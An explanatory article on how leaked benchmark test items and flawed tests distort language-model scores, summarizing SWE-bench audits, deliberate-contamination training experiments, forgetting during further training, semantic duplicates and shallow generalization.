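Engineers examined the tests for 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a programmer who fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail. OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass these without inside information, the highest score possible through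 skill alone would be 83.6%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%.

OpenAI looked for exposure by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash produced the original fix with the correct line numbers when given only a problem's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint, which is weaker evidence because the hint suggested much of the answer. GPT-5 could see the real solutions and could have leaked them, so a second model checked for leaks in the strongest cases. The same search on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix reproduced word for word. OpenAI published examples for all three models but not a count, so the audit proves exposure but doesn't measure how much it raised any model's score.

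Faulty tests lower the score of a model that solves the problems, while exposure can raise the score of a model that doesn't. Both faults can affect the same problem. GPT-5.2 passed 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the idea that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. A model without that memory could write a working fix and still fail the tests.

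Each fault needs its own fix, because correcting the tests would not remove the solutions from a model's weights, and new problems can also have bad tests.

Errors in an answer key can help detect recall. Islam and colleagues cite an error rate of 5% for GSM8K. If a model solved every problem correctly, its answers would differ from the key wherever the key is wrong. A model that instead gives the key's wrong answers has probably memorized them.

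### Problems with no answer to recall

A model can't recall an answer that did not exist when its training ended. New contest problems come close to meeting this condition, but only for models trained before the contest. Even then, a new problem may closely resemble an old one, so a model could recall the method and apply it to new numbers, which is often the skill the contest is meant to test.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measured how well 80 models predicted 7,000 samples of text published in July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. They removed near-duplicates within their collection, but warn that using newly published text does not by itself rule out contamination. New text often quotes old text, and Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia controls contained such reused passages.

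Forecasting questions guard better against recalled answers, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its prediction. A model may still do well by recalling how often similar events happened in the past, but that is generalization from many cases. The protection disappears if researchers test the model on past events instead, because it may have trained on news reports of the outcome or may find them through a web search.

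Open problems in mathematics provide the clearest cases. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

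Claude can't have recalled this proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because no earlier proof existed. It may well have recalled known theorems and techniques along the way, as a human mathematician would. Alpöge also guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is strong evidence that a model working with a mathematician can go far beyond its training data. But a model that can solve new problems may still have memorized old ones, so the proof doesn't show how much of the same model's score on AIME 2024 or SWE-bench Verified comes from recalled answers.

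## How much leaked test items raise benchmark scores

It is possible to prove that a model trained on test items without knowing how much they raised its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a case in which the effect could be small or very large. Researchers gave GSM8K problems to Baidu's public model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and let it keep writing after each answer. Over many runs, it produced 80.1% of the benchmark's test problems, along with their answers, when they were not in the prompt. The model normally scores 91.2% on GSM8K. Counting every leaked problem as wrong lowers this to 17.2%, a drop of 74 points. But if the model could have solved nine out of ten of those problems without having seen them in training, the leak added only about 7 points.

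To measure the effect directly, researchers leak test items on purpose:

1. Take a training corpus that doesn't contain the benchmark.
2. Make several versions of it with different numbers of copies of the test items, removing other text so that the total length stays the same.
3. Train the same kind of model on each version.
4. Subtract the score of the model trained without test items from the scores of the others.

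Comparing models trained with and without the test items measures how much leakage raises a benchmark score. Counterfactual memorization uses the same comparison for individual training examples. It takes less compute to train one model and randomly choose how many copies of each test item, including zero, go into its training data. The risk is that training on one question helps the model answer another.

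### From no copies to 3,162

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used the more compute-intensive design of training models from scratch. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and their training data combined educational web pages with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's.

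Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test items scored barely higher than those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply towards the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, and the threshold probably depends on how much other text is in the training data, so 100 copies is not a general rule.

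They then tested two altered versions of the problems. One reworded the text but kept the numbers, and the other changed only the numbers and therefore the answers. With up to 316 copies in the training data, accuracy on both versions was at most 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000. The gains came from memorizing the text rather than learning mathematics. But models this small can solve almost no MATH problems with or without the leak, so the result doesn't show what a more capable model would learn from the same solutions.

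### Loss falls before accuracy rises

A single copy was enough to change the models' loss on the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses for each number of copies:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. They estimated E at 3.594 nats per token for uncontaminated data. Almost every model trained on one or more copies of the test items had a loss below this estimate. They conclude that, if the curve holds, training on one copy lowers loss more than unlimited computation on clean data would.

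That conclusion depends on extending a curve from five small models to infinity. The estimate of 3.594 also looks too high, since it implies that even the best possible model would give the correct next token in a solution a typical probability below 3%. It is safer to conclude that one copy noticeably lowers the loss but barely changes accuracy.

Accuracy improves later than loss because the model has to write a whole solution. To have a 50% chance of sampling one particular 200-token solution, it must give each token a probability of about 0.9965. Raising the typical probability from 0.03 to 0.3 lowers the loss by 2.3 nats per token, but the chance of producing the whole solution is still negligible. A contamination test based on loss can therefore detect a leak too small to affect the score.

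### Temperature and solution length

For the same reason, the benefit of a leak depends on how the model generates its answers. The temperature, τ, controls how random the sampling is. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature close to 0 gives greedy decoding, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a model has memorized a 200-token solution, and at each step it gives the memorized token a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01. At a temperature of 1, it has a 13% chance of reproducing the whole solution. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the memorized token's probability to 0.9999 and the chance of reproducing the whole solution to 98%.

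In the MATH experiment, scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40, but only halved the already tiny scores of models trained on ten or fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that outsiders could test for contamination by raising the temperature. This might work for long solutions, because a model that can reason has many correct ways to finish after an unexpected token, while one that has only memorized the solution has one. It would work less well for short answers, which a model can memorize well enough to reproduce even with random sampling.

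The researchers found that the loss on a memorized solution usually depends on the position t of the token:

loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

Here E is the loss that remains late in a solution, and A and α describe how much higher the loss is at the start and how quickly it falls. The probability of generating a solution of T tokens is then approximately

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

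Three made-up cases with the same chance of success at 100 tokens give very different results at 1,000:

| How the loss changes along the solution | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant (E = 0.009, A = 0) | 41% | 0.01% |
| Falls slowly (E = 0, A = 0.05, α = 0.5) | 41% | 4.7% |
| Falls quickly (E = 0, A = 0.5, α = 1.5) | 41% | 38% |

In the last case, the model's predictions become so certain after the first part of the solution that extra length hardly matters. This pattern appeared only with heavy contamination. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

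### Multiple-choice questions need fewer copies

On a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, so a small change in loss can change the answer. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models on a mix of seven such benchmarks, with each question repeated 4, 12, 32 or 144 times or left out, and all of these groups in the same training run. Every benchmark contained near-duplicate questions or questions whose text gave away the answer to another, so they filtered these out first.

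| Model size | Left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

These models also trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Four copies raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 15 points, while ten copies of MATH had little effect on models of up to 344 million parameters. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the type of question probably matters more, since the 350-million-parameter model in the table gained 11 points from four copies.

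### Dilution and forgetting

Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which weakens the effect of a leak. Bordt and colleagues gave a 124-million-parameter model the leaked questions early in training, between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, and then continued with new text. At 60 tokens per parameter, the model still did better on every group of leaked questions than on questions it had never seen. By 140, it did no better on the leaked questions, even those repeated 144 times, than on the unseen ones.

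The new text was essential, because when the researchers instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the leaked questions shrank but did not disappear. The timing of the copies also mattered. In models that saw them throughout training, the most evenly spaced copies had the strongest effect, stronger than copies concentrated near the end.

Forgetting also occurred in a larger model. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, and about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

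One possible cause is weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay, the share of an earlier update that remains after T steps is

(1 − γλ)^T

With a learning rate of γ = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update's direct contribution is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot test questions faster than this formula predicts, so they used it to estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The estimate is rough because an early update can influence later ones even after its direct contribution has faded. Weight decay can't be the only cause of forgetting, since Schaeffer and colleagues trained without it and still found that extra text reduced the leak's effect.

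In the experiment, further training on fresh text made models better at predicting mathematics in general but weakened what they had memorized. When the data contained enough copies of the test set, the weakened memorization outweighed the general improvement, and loss on the test set got worse. This took about 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model but only one for the 93-million-parameter model.

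Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, studied how additional training data dilutes the effect of leaked test questions. They trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, inserting test questions between 0 and 256 times. With 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on some benchmarks. With 500 billion, the same number of copies generally had less effect. When copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final one-billion-parameter model showed no sign of having memorized the questions.

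A model can retain useful information from leaked test items even after its score advantage has nearly disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP (short Python programming problems) test sets to the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. They used existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained a clean version of each for comparison. The contaminated models' advantage rose at first, then fell almost to zero. It returned when they fine-tuned both versions on each benchmark's official training problems, which don't include the test items. The renewed advantage was more than 2 points in all but one case, and at most about 4.

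Gaps of 2 to 4 points are uncertain because the error bars account for the limited number of test items but not for variation between training runs. If the effect is real, a developer who tests a model only before fine-tuning could miss contamination that affects the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning can also remove the benefit of a leak. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, loss on the test set fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it, stayed about the same for those that had seen 10, and rose for those that had seen more. Heavily contaminated models had memorized more of the test solutions, and they forgot these faster than they learned to predict new ones. If a model's test score drops after fine-tuning, a leak may therefore have inflated its earlier score.

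### Questions with no derivable answer

In these experiments, a model may answer a leaked question by recall, reasoning or both. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) rules out reasoning. Each of its 2,048 programming tasks has a unique key and four possible values to insert into a program. A private list determines the correct value for each key, and nothing in the task reveals that value. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of success.

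Singh divided the tasks in half and trained two adapters for each model and programming language, one on each half of the answers. Every task therefore had one adapter trained on its answer and one that was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison. The training data contained each answer in two formats, repeated 32 times in each format.

| Model | Language | Original task | Reworded | Renamed tables or fields |
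|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | +3.22 points | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | +7.20 points | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | +10.66 points | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | +4.26 points | +4.09 | +4.51 |

There is nothing to work out in this task, so all of the gain must come from memorized answers. The experiment shows that such a gain can survive rewording, but it makes this unusually easy because the key stays the same in every version. A model that has memorized which value goes with each key can ignore the rest of the task. Schaeffer's reworded MATH problems kept no such key.

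The size of the gains is specific to Singh's settings. Singh reduced the adapters to between 28% and 44% of their full strength and sampled at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.8. Stronger adapters or greedy decoding might have produced much larger gains. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary if the training were repeated.

### Test items in other words

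A training set can contain the substance of a test item without its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates, which they define as training items that teach a model enough to solve a test item. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a function that does the same thing with a different method and variable names.

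They searched the training data of OLMo 3 in three steps:

1. They used a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They did this for 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. For each test item, they found the training texts with the closest embeddings.
3. They had a language model judge whether samples of up to 100 close matches per dataset were semantic duplicates, and a stronger model check the ones it accepted.

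Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, had at least one semantic duplicate. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate.

False positives could inflate the figures, since one wrong label makes a problem count as duplicated. If the judges wrongly accepted 1.4% of unrelated texts, and these errors were independent, about 76% of problems with 100 candidates each would have a false duplicate. In a check against human labels, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, though the second judge presumably removed many of these errors. Two other results are harder to explain by labeling errors. The single closest text was a duplicate for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, and about 40% of the close matches sampled for MBPP were duplicates.

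Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the filters that developers use to remove test items from training data. They measured the share of the semantic duplicates that each would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character passage, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| OLMo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
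| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These filters look for shared wording, so they miss duplicates that are worded differently. The comparison may also somewhat understate how well they work, because OLMo's developers had already filtered the data and may have removed the easiest cases. But that filtering also missed exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic-grid puzzles, in OLMo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The developers have since fixed this error.

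### Training on half a benchmark

Semantic duplicates affect scores only if models learn something useful from them. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, with step-by-step reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on the original items in both halves and on a control benchmark meant to require similar skills. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with ranges where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

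| Benchmark | Duplicates | Half used for training | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0.0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP | Exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

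MuSR consists of long reasoning problems such as murder mysteries. The model improved as much on unseen problems as on those whose duplicates it had trained on, so recall of particular answers can't explain the gain. Training on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings changed accuracy by less than 3 points. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that gains extend to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

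The other two benchmarks don't follow that pattern. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles gave little or no benefit, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. The original model had also trained on about half of the real puzzles, so many of the "unseen" ones were not new to it. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy more on the control, HumanEval, than on MBPP. That looks like a broader improvement in programming, although the gain on HumanEval is only about twice its standard error.

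Even for MuSR, there is only weak evidence that the gains are confined to one benchmark. Its control is TrueDetective, a set of detective stories on which OLMo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing. The stories are so hard that a model could become considerably better at mysteries and still get most of them wrong. ZebraLogic's control consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

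Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They then fine-tuned three models with seven to nine billion parameters on 10,000 examples. These included 500 duplicates, four for each problem in half of MuSR. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models fine-tuned on clean data.

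The clean and contaminated versions of OLMo 3 did not differ at the fifth pass. Part of OLMo 3's gain came from a decline in the clean model, whose accuracy on unseen problems fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The results for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are more convincing because both versions improved, and the contaminated ones improved more. However, the rate is less realistic than it sounds, because OLMo 3's later training data contained no duplicates of MuSR, and simple Python functions are probably much more common in training data than MuSR-style puzzles.

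### Why the experiments disagree about transfer

The benefit of a leak disappeared in the MATH experiment when the researchers reworded the problems, but in the MuSR experiment it extended to problems the model had never seen in any form. Two other studies help explain the difference.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, leaked 100 GSM8K problems into the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and compared the change in accuracy on these problems with the change on 100 others. They trained each model four times. Leaking a problem raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and 19 points on new wordings that kept the same numbers and answer, so about 76% of the benefit carried over (95% interval 50% to 113%). Comparing scores on original and reworded problems, a common way to look for contamination, would have revealed only about 6 of the 25 points.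 The effects differed greatly between models, and some of the apparent gain arose because fine-tuning harmed the models' other arithmetic more than their performance on the leaked problems.

Wei and colleagues found much less transfer in models that saw test items during pretraining. On most benchmarks, these models did no better on unseen questions, and training on paraphrases of MMLU questions did not help with the originals. The researchers also inserted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, into the pretraining data. The more copies they inserted, the less accurate the models were when tested in fill-in-the-blank form.

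| Study | Model size | When the items leaked | Effect on reworded or equivalent items | Effect on unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34–344 million | Pretraining | None | Not tested |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | Pretraining | None on MMLU | Little, sometimes negative |
| Opoku and Banahene | 1–1.7 billion | Fine-tuning | +19 points | Used as the baseline |
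| Spiesberger and colleagues, MuSR | 7 billion | Fine-tuning | About +20 points | About +20 points |

Model size is only part of the explanation. A model that can't do algebra has no skill for a leaked solution to improve, but Wei's eight-billion-parameter models showed little transfer, while much smaller models showed a lot after fine-tuning. The training stage seems to matter more. In pretraining, a few test items are scattered among billions of tokens of unrelated text, whereas fine-tuning concentrates on them after the model has learned the underlying language and skills.

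The form of the training examples may also matter. Both the MATH and MuSR experiments included worked solutions, but MATH's are often brief, while Claude's reasoning for MuSR spelled out each step. Spiesberger and colleagues got larger gains with a better teacher model, so some of the improvement came from the quality of the reasoning. Wei's test questions came with answers but no reasoning. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

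The training method can also affect whether a gain extends beyond the leaked benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct solutions, Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models had an advantage only on those benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on two others, GSMPlus and HumanEval. The HumanEval result is better evidence of a general improvement because its problems are separate from the leaked ones. GSMPlus uses edited versions of GSM8K's problems, so recalling a leaked solution might still help.

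### Memorization, generalization or a third case?

A model that improves on unseen MuSR problems is generalizing, but this generalization is shallow because the patterns it has learned may hold only within one benchmark. Suppose the murderer in every mystery in a benchmark is the only suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. A model that learns to check for all three will solve new mysteries from the same source, but it may fail on a detective story that hides the motive or has two murderers.

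Shallow generalization is a narrow form of generalization, not a third kind of learning. In the fine-tuning experiment, the duplicates of one half of the test items were practice problems for the other half. New puzzles in MuSR's style, unrelated to any test item, might have had the same effect. To find out, researchers would need to fine-tune another model on such puzzles. If it improved just as much on the unseen half, the cause would be practice with the format, not contamination.

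Extraction tests and held-back questions from the same benchmark can't detect this kind of inflation, because the model can solve new questions of that type. Tests that change the task are more likely to detect it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder, but a model that had learned only the usual form of each task would also do worse.

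Spiesberger and colleagues discuss an objection to treating leaked test items as a problem. Developers may reasonably aim to cover all common tasks in training, so that few tasks are unfamiliar to the model. On this view, training on a hundred ways to flatten a list makes a model a better programming assistant, and it would be strange to remove those examples because a benchmark also includes that task. The researchers accept this aim as valid, but reply that developers should then say openly that the test is no longer separate from the training data, and that even very good coverage may not be equivalent to handling new kinds of problem.

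The objection is persuasive for MBPP, because people often need simple Python functions and a high score correctly predicts that a model can write them. It is much weaker for MuSR, because hardly anyone needs a model to solve artificial murder mysteries. Researchers use them because they hope that success will indicate an ability to reason about other things. If training on similar mysteries raises the score by 20 points without improving that ability, the score no longer measures it.
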